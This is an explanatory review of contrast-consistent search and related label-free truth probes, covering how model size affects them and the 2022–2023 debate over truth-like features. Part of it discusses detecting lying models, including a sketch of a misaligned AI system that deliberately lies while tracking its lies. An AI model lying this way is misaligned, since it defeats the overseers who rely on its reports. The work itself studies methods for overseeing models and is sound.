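# How unsupervised truth discovery in language model activations changes with model size

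## What label-free truth probes are, and how model size could affect them

Label-free truth probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal state as input and sort statements into two groups, ideally the true and the false. Researchers fit them without labeling the statements as true or false. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

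A larger model could make such a probe more or less accurate. Larger models usually encode more facts, which should help. But they may also encode more things that have the same logical structure as truth, such as what a person in the text believes, and a method without labels has little information to distinguish these from truth. Which effect is larger depends on how the probes work and how people score them.

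### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long, and these vectors are the model's activations. The last token's vector can carry information about all the text before it, and work on CCS mostly uses this vector from a single layer.

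Studies differ in which layer they probe and in the kind of model they use. An encoder-decoder model reads the whole input with one stack of layers, the encoder, and produces its output with another. A decoder-only model, the design behind most current chatbots, processes everything from left to right in a single stack. Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, and tried both stacks in encoder-decoder models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, used the encoder's output for two models and layer 30 of 80 for a decoder-only one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, picked the layer where CCS did best on an unaltered set of maths problems, which requires labels.

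A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Geometrically, it measures how far a text's vector lies along a fixed direction in the space of activations. If a linear probe can separate two kinds of text, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, in a form that takes almost no further computation to extract. The usual goal of probing, according to *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023), is to measure what information a model contains, and probing does this more directly than prompting, which only shows what the model outputs.

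### Why anyone would do without labels

Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements whose truth values are known. This is easy for questions like "Are cats mammals?", but the method fails for questions that people cannot answer or that they confidently answer wrongly.

Burns and colleagues started from a related problem, which is that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may output errors that the raters cannot detect. They argued that scale alone would probably not fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective and not from a lack of capability. A probe fitted to human labels may similarly learn to predict what the labellers would say. Even perfect labels would only record what is true, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows. (They use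 "knowledge" as shorthand for the real-world information that a model's weights encode, so the word need not imply that models have beliefs.) Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that an unsupervised probe at least does not assume that the model's truth values agree with those of human annotators.

Label-free truth probes are most useful on questions whose answers nobody can check, but every accuracy figure in this literature comes from questions whose answers people already have. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on other questions could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

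### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way. Farquhar and colleagues later challenged this by proving that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

The procedure starts by building a contrast pair for each yes-no question $q_i$, which is two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, $x_i^+$ might be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x_i^-$ "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a movie review. The researcher runs the model on both texts and stores the activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$. If the activations come from an encoder, the candidate answer has to be part of the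 encoder's input, since otherwise the two vectors would be identical.

Two things now distinguish the halves of a pair. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The wording difference is the more conspicuous of the two, and a method that looks for conspicuous differences would find it first. To remove it, CCS subtracts from each vector the mean of its own half of the data:

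$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ the average over all the "No" texts. After this step, the "Yes" and "No" vectors no longer form separate clusters. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this as removing the most salient feature of the pair differences. Most implementations also rescale the vectors, though Burns and colleagues found that the method does not depend on rescaling.

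A linear map followed by a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

The weights $\theta$ and the offset $b$ are all that CCS learns; the language model itself stays fixed. Writing $p_i^+$ for $p(x_i^+)$ and $p_i^-$ for $p(x_i^-)$, the loss for one pair is

$$L_i = \underbrace{\left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

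and training minimises its average over all pairs. To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes":

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\right]$$

Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. These sum to 1.1, which is 0.1 above 1, so the consistency term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The smaller value is 0.2, so the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The loss is the sum of the two terms, 0.05. The averaged prediction is $(0.9 + (1 - 0.2))/2 = 0.85$, a fairly firm "Yes".

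| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, or on the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for everything. The row with 0.4 twice shows that an uninformative probe does slightly better with outputs below 0.5, although there is no truth-related reason to prefer low numbers. Farquhar and colleagues fixed this by taking the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which reduces the loss in the worked example to 0.02. Later work often uses their version, so raw loss values are not comparable across papers.

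The confidence term does more than rule out the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem removed each term in turn, on one layer of the decoder-only model Llama-2-7b. Without the consistency term, accuracy on three sets of simple statements stayed at 96% or above. Without the confidence term, it fell to between 64% and 70%, and blocking the 0.5 solution by other means did not restore it. They explain that a probe gets confident outputs most easily along a direction in which the activations vary a lot, so the term favours high-variance directions, whatever they encode. When they trained with the confidence term alone on movie reviews, the learned direction had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. CCS was motivated by logical consistency, but much of its success seems to come from this preference for high-variance directions.

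Training starts from random weights, and the resulting probe can depend on them. Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. Farquhar and colleagues reported all of their 50 runs. Whether a study reports one run or all of them matters on some datasets. Over 30 random starts, Schouten and Bloem found almost no variation in accuracy on several datasets, but a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on one.

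### Clustering the paired differences

If variance explains much of CCS's accuracy, a simpler method might do about as well. Burns and colleagues tried one in the same paper, contrastive representation clustering (CRC). It takes the difference between the two normalised vectors of each pair, $\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$, finds the first principal component of these differences, and assigns each question to one of two groups by the sign of its projection onto that component. CRC uses no consistency loss, and its accuracy came close to that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues added k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the same differences into two groups around two centres.

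A toy model, which comes from none of these papers, makes it easier to see why differences work and when they stop working. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the right answer to question $i$ is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No", and suppose that

$$\phi(x_i^+) = c_i + a + s_i t, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = c_i + b - s_i t$$

The vector $c_i$ stands for everything the two texts share, $a$ and $b$ for the traces of the words "Yes" and "No", and $t$ for the direction that encodes truth. If half of the right answers are "Yes", the $s_i$ average to zero, and subtracting the means removes $a$ and $b$. Taking the difference between the halves then cancels $c_i$ and leaves exactly $2 s_i t$.

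That derivation used balanced answers. If the average of the $s_i$ is $\bar{s}$, the difference becomes $2(s_i - \bar{s})t$. With 90% "Yes" answers, $\bar{s}$ is 0.8 and the "Yes" questions sit at $0.4t$, close enough to the threshold that a little noise would push some of them across it. With 100%, the difference is zero. The original experiments all used balanced labels, as *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out, but a researcher with unlabelled questions cannot check the balance. Real activations don't always follow this algebra. When Canavan and colleagues trained only on correct solutions to maths problems, CCS and the principal-component method got much worse, as expected. When they trained only on incorrect solutions, they were surprised to find that both methods did at least as well as with balanced data.

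Suppose a character in the text also has a view on each question, with $r_i = +1$ where she favours "Yes" and $-1$ where she favours "No", and that the model encodes agreement with her along a direction $u$ perpendicular to $t$. The differences become $2 s_i t + 2 r_i u$. If her opinions are unrelated to the truth, the variances along $t$ and $u$ are $4|t|^2$ and $4|u|^2$. The first principal component lies along the longer of $t$ and $u$, and k-means also splits the data along that direction. A probe trained with labels would recover $s_i$ perfectly whichever is longer.

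This comparison of lengths is one way to measure salience, which is how strongly a feature stands out in the activations. But Burns and colleagues observe that a network can stretch one direction and compensate in the next layer without changing its behaviour, so variance depends partly on arbitrary scaling. They therefore also tested a variant of CRC that searches for a direction with two tight groups, by minimising the variance within the groups relative to the total. That variant ignores length, so in the noise-free toy model it gives $t$ and $u$ exactly the same score and provides no basis for choosing between them.

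### Which group is true, and what counts as a good score

None of these methods determines which of its two groups contains the true answers. In the table of losses, the rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) have the same loss but give opposite answers. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) attributes this to the symmetry of the loss, which doesn't change when the two texts of a pair are swapped, so the random starting weights determine which of the two opposite answers the probe gives. A principal component has the same ambiguity because a direction and its opposite explain equal variance.

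Evaluations use labels to decide which of a probe's two orientations counts as "true". Burns and colleagues computed accuracy both ways and reported the higher number, and Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation with the higher AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random true case above a random false one. This gives the method only one bit of outside information, but it means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. On 400 balanced test questions, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 2.5 points, and taking the better of two orientations raises its expected value to about 52%. Accuracy slightly above 50% is therefore very weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

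In principle, logic could also determine the sign. If two statements land in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group that statement falls into is the false one. Burns and colleagues sketched this idea but didn't use it in their evaluations. It assumes that the groups already separate true statements from false ones, but groups based on a reasonably consistent person's opinions would pass the same test.

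To interpret a probe's accuracy, one needs to know how high and how low it could have been on the same activations. The labelled ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained with the true answers, usually by logistic regression on the two vectors of each pair. A label-free score of 58% is excellent if the ceiling is 60%, but close to failure if it is 95%. Papers measure this ceiling differently. Burns and colleagues measured it on held-out questions. Farquhar and colleagues reported accuracy on the training data, which can be far too high because a linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels.

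The floor is the accuracy of a probe with random weights and no training, and it is often well above 50%. In the toy model without a competitor, every paired difference lies along $t$, so almost any direction sorts the questions perfectly once the sign is fixed. A high floor means that the result comes mostly from the contrast pairs rather than the training.

### What could change with size

A label-free method's score depends on at least three quantities, and increasing model size could raise some of them while lowering others. So if the same method scores lower on a large model than on a small one, that doesn't show that the large model encodes less about what is true.

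The labelled ceiling shows whether a linear probe can read truth from the activations at all. Burns and colleagues say that the model must be capable of evaluating the statement and must actually evaluate it while reading. If a model cannot do arithmetic, a probe cannot find the answer to "Is 22+59=237?" in its activations. Greater size should help with such questions and make little difference on ones that small models already handle. The second condition is less predictable, since a model might be able to work out an answer but not do so because the prompt doesn't require it.

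Then there is the question of how much of the readable information a method finds without labels. A simple index for this is the ceiling share:

$$\text{ceiling share} = \frac{\text{label-free accuracy} - 50}{\text{labelled ceiling} - 50}$$

Both accuracies are percentages on balanced yes-no data. The share is 100% if the label-free probe matches the labelled one and 0% if it performs at chance. The papers above do not report the share, but it can be calculated from the accuracies they do report. It is a rough measure of how salient truth is, and it becomes unreliable when the ceiling, the labelled probe's accuracy, is low. With a ceiling of 55%, for example, guessing gives a share of 40%, because the choice of sign raises its accuracy to 52%.

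A label-free method can miss information that is present in the activations. *How well do truth probes generalise?* gives this as the reason to expect better results from labelled probes where truth is not salient. Farquhar and colleagues report an apparent example on a topic-classification dataset. Every unsupervised method they tried on T5-11B, an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters, performed at about chance, although logistic regression could solve the task. They concluded that the model encodes the information linearly, but perhaps not saliently enough for these methods to find it. Their logistic regression score is a training accuracy, so the example is only suggestive.

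Model size could also affect the number and strength of other salient features. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to be good at simulating what other people believe, because that helps to predict what those people write. Internet text comes from rival political groups, different cultures and believers in various superstitions. A feature that tracks such a person's beliefs obeys the same consistency rules as truth, so more of these features, or more prominent ones, would make a label-free method more likely to settle on the wrong direction. The harm from a competing feature seems to depend on its prominence. Canavan and colleagues planted extra features in maths problems for an 8-billion-parameter model. Most methods' scores fell by over 10 points when a character endorsed one of the solutions, but barely changed when the planted feature was grammatical tense.

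The width of a model's activations may also matter, regardless of what the model has learned. With 1,000 contrast pairs and activations of 8,000 numbers each, the 2,000 vectors will almost always be linearly independent, apart from the two constraints added by mean subtraction. Every even split of the training questions, however meaningless, then has some linear probe with a CCS loss of practically zero. Larger models tend to have longer activation vectors, so on a fixed dataset the loss rules out fewer probes, and the pull towards high-variance directions has more influence on which one is found.

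These quantities can combine to make the headline accuracy misleading. The next table shows this with invented numbers for three sizes of an imaginary model, tested on texts in which a character voices opinions unrelated to the truth.

| Invented model | Labelled ceiling | Label-free accuracy | Ceiling share | Same probe scored against the character's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 66% | 80% | 53% |
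| Medium | 84% | 75.5% | 75% | 55% |
| Large | 95% | 59% | 20% | 90% |

From the small to the medium model, label-free accuracy rises by almost ten points. All of the gain comes from the higher ceiling, since the method recovers a slightly smaller share of what the ceiling allows. From medium to large, the ceiling keeps rising but label-free accuracy falls sharply, because the probe now tracks the character's opinion instead of truth. In the toy model, the length of $t$ might have doubled from 1 to 2 while that of $u$ grew from 0.5 to 3. Truth would then be more prominent in absolute terms in the large model than in the small one, but a method that picks the longest direction would still miss it.

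An average can hide this kind of switch. If half of the random starts on the large model found truth and scored 95%, and the other half found the opinion and scored 50% on truth, the mean would be 72.5% and the ceiling share 50%. These results would look like one mediocre probe, although the runs found two kinds of good probe, one for truth and one for the opinion. Reporting only the run with the lowest loss would give either 95% or 50%, and which one would be nearly random if the two kinds of solution had nearly the same loss.

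All of this assumes that the models differ only in size, which is rarely true. Farquhar and colleagues tested an encoder-decoder family at 11 billion parameters and a decoder-only model at 70 billion. The training also differed, and they took activations from different parts of the network. Any of these differences, rather than size, could explain a gap between the scores.

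## December 2022: the first results, on six models of different kinds

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six well-known models of very different kinds to learn whether a probe could find truth without labels. Theirs are the first results from which a ceiling share can be calculated. They did not set out to study size, though the gaps between the six models are large enough that a reader might attribute them to it.

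### The experiment

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder-only models, which process a whole text in one stack of layers and don't generate a continuation. GPT-J is decoder-only. The other three, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, are encoder-decoder models. UnifiedQA is T5 with further training on question answering, and the BigScience project built T0 by training T5 on a large collection of tasks written as prompts.

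Of the ten datasets, two ask whether a review is positive, two ask for the topic of a text, and two ask about the relation between two passages, such as whether one implies the other. The rest involve likely causes and effects, story endings, yes-no questions and everyday physical reasoning. A text counts as "true" in this experiment if it ends in the correct answer to a classification question, and only some of these questions concern facts about the world.

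Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the answers, and used 60% for fitting and 40% for testing. They wrote each question in about nine wordings. For each dataset, they fitted CCS to all the wordings together ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

Burns and colleagues compared the probes with zero-shot answers, meaning whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so they shifted the threshold until half of the predictions went each way. This calibration raised zero-shot accuracy by about five points. Encoder-only models can't easily answer questions this way, so they first fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and ran CCS on the same fine-tuned versions.

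The table gives average accuracy in per cent over all datasets and wordings. The last column is calculated from the CCS score and the labelled ceiling.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC, principal component | CRC, two tight groups | Labelled ceiling | Ceiling share of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 41% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 | 79% |
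| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 78.1 | 42% |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 84.6 | 62% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 89.8 | 81% |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 90.5 | 68% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 63% |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its training had included most of the test datasets. Over the other five models, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by an average of four points, and its accuracy varied about half as much from one prompt wording to another. Most of the four-point gain comes from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points better. Without T5, the average gain is less than two points. T5 had the most to gain from a method that doesn't use the model's outputs, because its own answers were not much better than guesses, while a probe trained with labels on its activations reached 84.6%.

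The ceiling shares range from 41% to 81%. Burns and colleagues estimate that the sampling error of an accuracy averaged over all datasets is at most 0.8 points. An error of that size in the CCS score would change a share by two or three points, so sampling error can't explain the 40-point gap between the lowest and highest shares.

Among the five models other than T0, those with higher ceilings tend to have higher shares. GPT-J and RoBERTa have the lowest ceilings, with shares of about 40%, while DeBERTa and UnifiedQA have the highest, with shares of about 80%. If larger models also had higher ceilings, this pattern would suggest that truth gets easier to find with scale. But averaging over tasks may produce some of the pattern by itself, because a model that can hardly do some of the tasks will have a low ceiling and a CCS score near chance on them.

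T0 doesn't fit the pattern. Its own answers and its labelled probe both scored 90.5%, the highest in the table, yet CCS achieved only about two thirds of the labelled probe's gain over chance. The principal-component method did much worse, at 65.3%, while the search for two tight groups reached 79.0%. Apparently the right and wrong answers formed fairly clean groups in T0's activations, but the direction of greatest variance often didn't separate them.

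### Why these scores are not a scaling curve

Burns and colleagues give almost no model sizes. Their reference list includes GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters. BigScience lists 11 billion parameters for every version of T0 except one, which has 3 billion, but Burns and colleagues don't specify which version they used. The sizes of the other models would have to come from other sources. Even with those sizes, the scores wouldn't form a scaling curve, because the models differ in too many other ways.

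| Model | Design | Further training | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder-only | Inference (MNLI) | Last layer |
| DeBERTa | Encoder-only | Inference (MNLI) | Last layer |
| GPT-J | Decoder-only | None reported | Last layer |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | None reported | Last encoder layer |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder-decoder | Question answering, including one test dataset | Last encoder layer |
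| T0 | Encoder-decoder | Many prompted tasks, including most test datasets | Last decoder layer |

T5 and UnifiedQA are the most useful pair to compare, because they share a design and Burns and colleagues read both from the encoder. From T5 to UnifiedQA, the ceiling rises by 5 points and CCS by almost 11, which raises the share from 62% to 81%. If the two models were the same size, all of that increase came from training on question answering. This would make sense, because such training rewards a model for working out the answer to a question. T5 may have had some of this training too, since the documentation of T5X, a Google library for training such models, describes a later version of T5 as pre-trained without the downstream tasks mixed in, which implies that the original was pre-trained with them.

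RoBERTa and DeBERTa are the other closely matched pair, with the same broad design, fine-tuning data and choice of layer. RoBERTa's share is 41% and DeBERTa's is 79%. Here size could explain part of the gap, but so could any difference in how their developers built and pre-trained them.

Fine-tuning on MNLI probably doesn't explain DeBERTa's high score, at least on easy material. Burns and colleagues also ran CCS on a DeBERTa without that fine-tuning, using Amazon reviews and a prompt that put the candidate answer before the review. CCS was 93.7% accurate, about the same as on the fine-tuned model with the usual prompts. Zero-shot answers, adapted to this format, were 71.6% accurate. They didn't repeat the check on the harder datasets, where training on inference would be more likely to help.

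For the encoder-decoder models, Burns and colleagues used whichever stack generally gave the lower CCS loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. They also split the input for T0, putting the question into the encoder and only the candidate answer into the decoder. T0's lower share compared with UnifiedQA may therefore reflect these choices as much as what T0 had learned.

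Sources also disagree about which of the ten datasets T0 was trained on. Burns and colleagues wrote that its training data covered all of them except RTE, a test of whether one text implies another. BigScience's list for T0++, the version with the broadest training, covers seven, leaving out RTE, QNLI and Story Cloze. By either count, T0 was trained on most of the ten datasets, so its high ceiling is not evidence about the effect of model size.

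GPT-J matters most for later work because it is the only decoder-only model of the six, but its result has a technical problem of its own. In the first version of the paper, Burns and colleagues mentioned that they had added an end-of-text token to GPT-J's inputs because it could make a difference. CCS uses the activations at the last token, so for GPT-J it used those of the added token instead of the answer. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults in the released code, includes the added token. The revised paper no longer mentions the token but reports the same CCS score for GPT-J, 61.7%. In *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) later looked for the causes of poor results on decoder-only models. Fabien Roger found in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that GPT-J's accuracy depends heavily on the last tokens of the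 prompt.

The share can also change a lot while the model and its activations stay the same. When Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all ten datasets together, T0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.8%, and its share rose from 68% to 86%. That 18-point rise in share is nearly as large as the difference between T5 and UnifiedQA. RoBERTa's share fell from 41% to 34%. Because changing only the probe's training data can move the share this much, a 20-point difference between two unlike models is weak evidence about the effect of size.

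### The misleading prefix

A probe that only repeated the model's output would be of little use when that output is false. To test for this, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of questions and absurd answers. For example, one answer was that telescopes work by using beams emitted by the eye, and another was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then also answer the real question wrongly, even if it encodes the right answer.

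The prefix had little effect on most models. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose own answers became less accurate, with calibrated zero-shot accuracy falling from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This result is striking, but it comes from one model. On the other five, the prefix lowered zero-shot accuracy by at most 2.8 points, so there was little loss for CCS to avoid. DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern, with CCS losing about 3 points and zero-shot less than 1.

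The result also depends on the encoder. When Burns and colleagues applied CCS to UnifiedQA's decoder instead, its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. They concluded that layers further from the output are more robust and less correlated with what the model outputs, and found that CCS was more accurate in the middle of the network than at the end for T5 and UnifiedQA. A decoder-only model has no encoder, but it does have middle layers. The results on GPT-J don't show whether those layers would be similarly robust, because the prefix raised its zero-shot accuracy by 3 points instead of lowering it.

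Burns and colleagues were unsure what the prefix does. Replacing its absurd answers with correct ones had much the same effect. They acknowledged that the prefix might lower accuracy just because it makes the input unlike what the model saw in training. They also collected the tokens to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability on film reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, these words were less prominent and many of the top tokens were numbers, which also appear among the absurd answers. They took this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context.

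A model imitating someone who gets everything wrong would call a good review negative, but UnifiedQA seems to have drifted towards answers unrelated to reviews. The test is therefore evidence that an encoder probe can stay accurate when the prompt is confusing. It doesn't show what a label-free probe would find if a model represented a character's wrong but coherent opinions.

### Is truth salient?

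Burns and colleagues concluded that truth tends to be a salient feature. They based this partly on the results of CRC, which scored within about a point of CCS on average, and partly on two further experiments.

The first tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on the others, which often have different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This rules out the possibility that CCS had only learned which answer was more common in a particular dataset, and it suggests that the models encode correctness in a similar way across tasks.

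In the second experiment they reduced the number of contrast pairs. CCS often did well with few pairs, and sometimes with just one, though results varied widely between datasets. They fitted these probes on the wording with the best zero-shot accuracy, which can only be identified with labels. Even with one pair, the means subtracted in normalisation must have come from a larger set of texts, because the mean of a single vector is the vector itself and subtracting it would leave nothing. This agrees with the list of code faults, which includes normalising the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

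A simpler explanation for why one pair could be enough is that a probe may already be accurate before any training. Burns and colleagues didn't report this floor. Roger later measured it on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90%, and found it very high. Trained probes did better, but not by much. The ceiling shares above are measured from 50%, so they credit CCS with any accuracy above 50% that a random direction would have achieved.

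The choice of questions leaves a larger gap in the argument. People agree on the answers in all ten datasets, so what is correct and what a typical person would answer nearly always coincide. In the toy model of paired differences, $r_i$ then equals $s_i$, and the difference between the two halves of a pair becomes

$$2 s_i t + 2 r_i u = 2 s_i (t + u)$$

The truth direction $t$ and the direction for a person's opinion combine into a single direction that is longer than either alone. A label-free method will find this combined direction more easily than $t$, but we can't tell from the method's accuracy how much each part contributes. If larger models represent people's opinions more strongly, scores on datasets like these could rise with model size even if truth became no more salient.

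Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable evaluation. They also did not have two sizes of any one model trained in the same way. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and, in far more capable systems, might one day recover beliefs that go beyond what humans know.

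## 2022 and 2023: the argument over how many truth-like features a larger model has

Burns expected label-free probes to face a new problem in models far larger than those of 2022. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, his companion post to the CCS paper, he considered "GPT-n", an imagined successor to GPT-3 that knows things no human knows. He guessed that 2022 models had a single truth-like feature, roughly "what a human would say is true". GPT-n might have a second, for what the model itself believes. Both would satisfy the same consistency rules, so CCS could find either.

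How serious this problem is depends on how many truth-like features a large model has and how strongly each one stands out. Burns expected very few, while Huben, and later Farquhar and colleagues, expected many. Nobody in the exchange had counted these features in models of two different sizes, so the dispute rested mostly on argument.

### Burns's worries about GPT-n

Burns gave three reasons why CCS might not find what GPT-n believes. He worried least that the method was still unreliable, because he expected ordinary refinement to fix that. He was more concerned that GPT-n might have a great deal of knowledge without ever computing whether a given sentence is true. For example, MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, has concepts that nothing connects to language. The third reason was that GPT-n would still learn by predicting human text, so it would also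 represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that instead.

To answer the worry about sentences, Burns imagined a prompt that lists very hard questions with correct answers that no human knows. A good enough predictor should continue the list with more correct answers. Representing which answers are true would help it do so, just as representing the sentiment of a text helps it predict the next words. Burns thought a prompt without the list might have the same effect if it made a truthful superhuman author seem reasonably likely.

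This argument also gives considerable support to the other side. It implies that a model computes a property when the property helps predict what a speaker will write, and many speakers are neither truthful nor superhuman. The feature the argument predicts is arguably the view of another simulated character who is always right.

### Listing the candidates

Burns's plan for separating the model's belief from human opinion relied on the assumption that GPT-n would consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. On a random question, the model might benefit from representing whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so would hardly help unless the prompt asked about him. A researcher could list the features by running CCS, then repeatedly searching for another low-loss direction uncorrelated with those already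 found. If the model's belief was on the list, a little more information would identify it. Burns usually imagined needing one to three more bits to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

In a model with wide activations, the search can also find directions that split the training questions meaninglessly but have almost no loss. The Hadamard matrix, a standard construction in combinatorics, gives 999 even splits of 1,000 questions, no two of them correlated. The search could therefore return hundreds of meaningless directions before the one that represents the model's belief. Checking the loss on held-out questions should remove most of these, but not a direction that tracks some real property of the questions.

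Requiring uncorrelated answers could also exclude truth, the feature the search is meant to find. Suppose CCS finds human opinion first, and people are right on 90% of the questions. On balanced data, truth and human opinion then have a correlation of 0.8, so a search that requires zero correlation can't return truth. The search would need questions that people get right only half the time, and choosing those requires knowing the answers.

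Some evidence soon suggested that the list of truth-like features might be long. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* criticized Burns's plan because many different linear probes reach high accuracy. But these probes may all be detecting one feature rather than different beliefs, since any probe that overlaps enough with the truth direction will give mostly correct answers.

The source of the missing bits is a bigger problem than their number. Ten yes-no questions can separate 1,024 candidates if each question rules out half of those remaining and somebody knows the answers. But questions with known answers can't rule out a candidate that matches expert opinion on everything experts can check, so Burns needed a criterion that works without known answers.

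### Questions that no human can answer

Burns proposed a criterion, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes, that uses questions GPT-n can answer and people can't. On these questions, a "what a human would say" feature should give "True" and "False" about equal probability, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. Someone applying the criterion would keep the confident feature.

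The probes would have to be trained on questions other than the unanswerable ones. The confidence term penalises outputs of 0.5, so training on unanswerable questions would push a probe away from the uncertainty that the test is meant to detect.

One reader objected that people are often confident when they are wrong, for instance because someone has deceived them. Burns replied that the researcher can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. That seems right for people in general but less so for particular people, such as a believer in astrology, who has firm answers to many questions that nobody can answer. A simulated superhuman speaker would also be confident, so the test would keep that candidate along with the model's belief.

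Burns considered one such speaker, a misaligned AI system whose answers GPT-n also represents. If the list includes both this system's answers and an honest system's, the misaligned system lies exactly where the two disagree. He supposed that deliberate lying requires keeping track of the lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the misaligned system's representations than from the honest one's. He offered this only as a rough sketch. The method requires a way to get separate activations for the two systems, and it wouldn't help with a character who is sincerely wrong.

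Another reader suggested testing implications. If a feature marks "P" and "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. People find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to keep up an equally detailed fiction, so a model's own beliefs might pass more of these tests than the beliefs it simulates. Farquhar and colleagues later expected extra consistency tests not to separate the two, because a simulated agent's beliefs would pass them as well. Both could be partly right if simulated beliefs pass most tests but fail slightly more often than the model's own. This difference would then probably shrink with size, since a larger model can simulate people more carefully.

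### Christiano's comments

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, thought the number of truth-like features was not the main issue. He wrote in comments under Burns's post that other such features would not be a big problem if truth had a very simple representation. A linear probe for truth is much simpler than a procedure that calculates answers designed to look true, and he thought stricter consistency checks could easily rule out any other truth-like feature simpler than that procedure.

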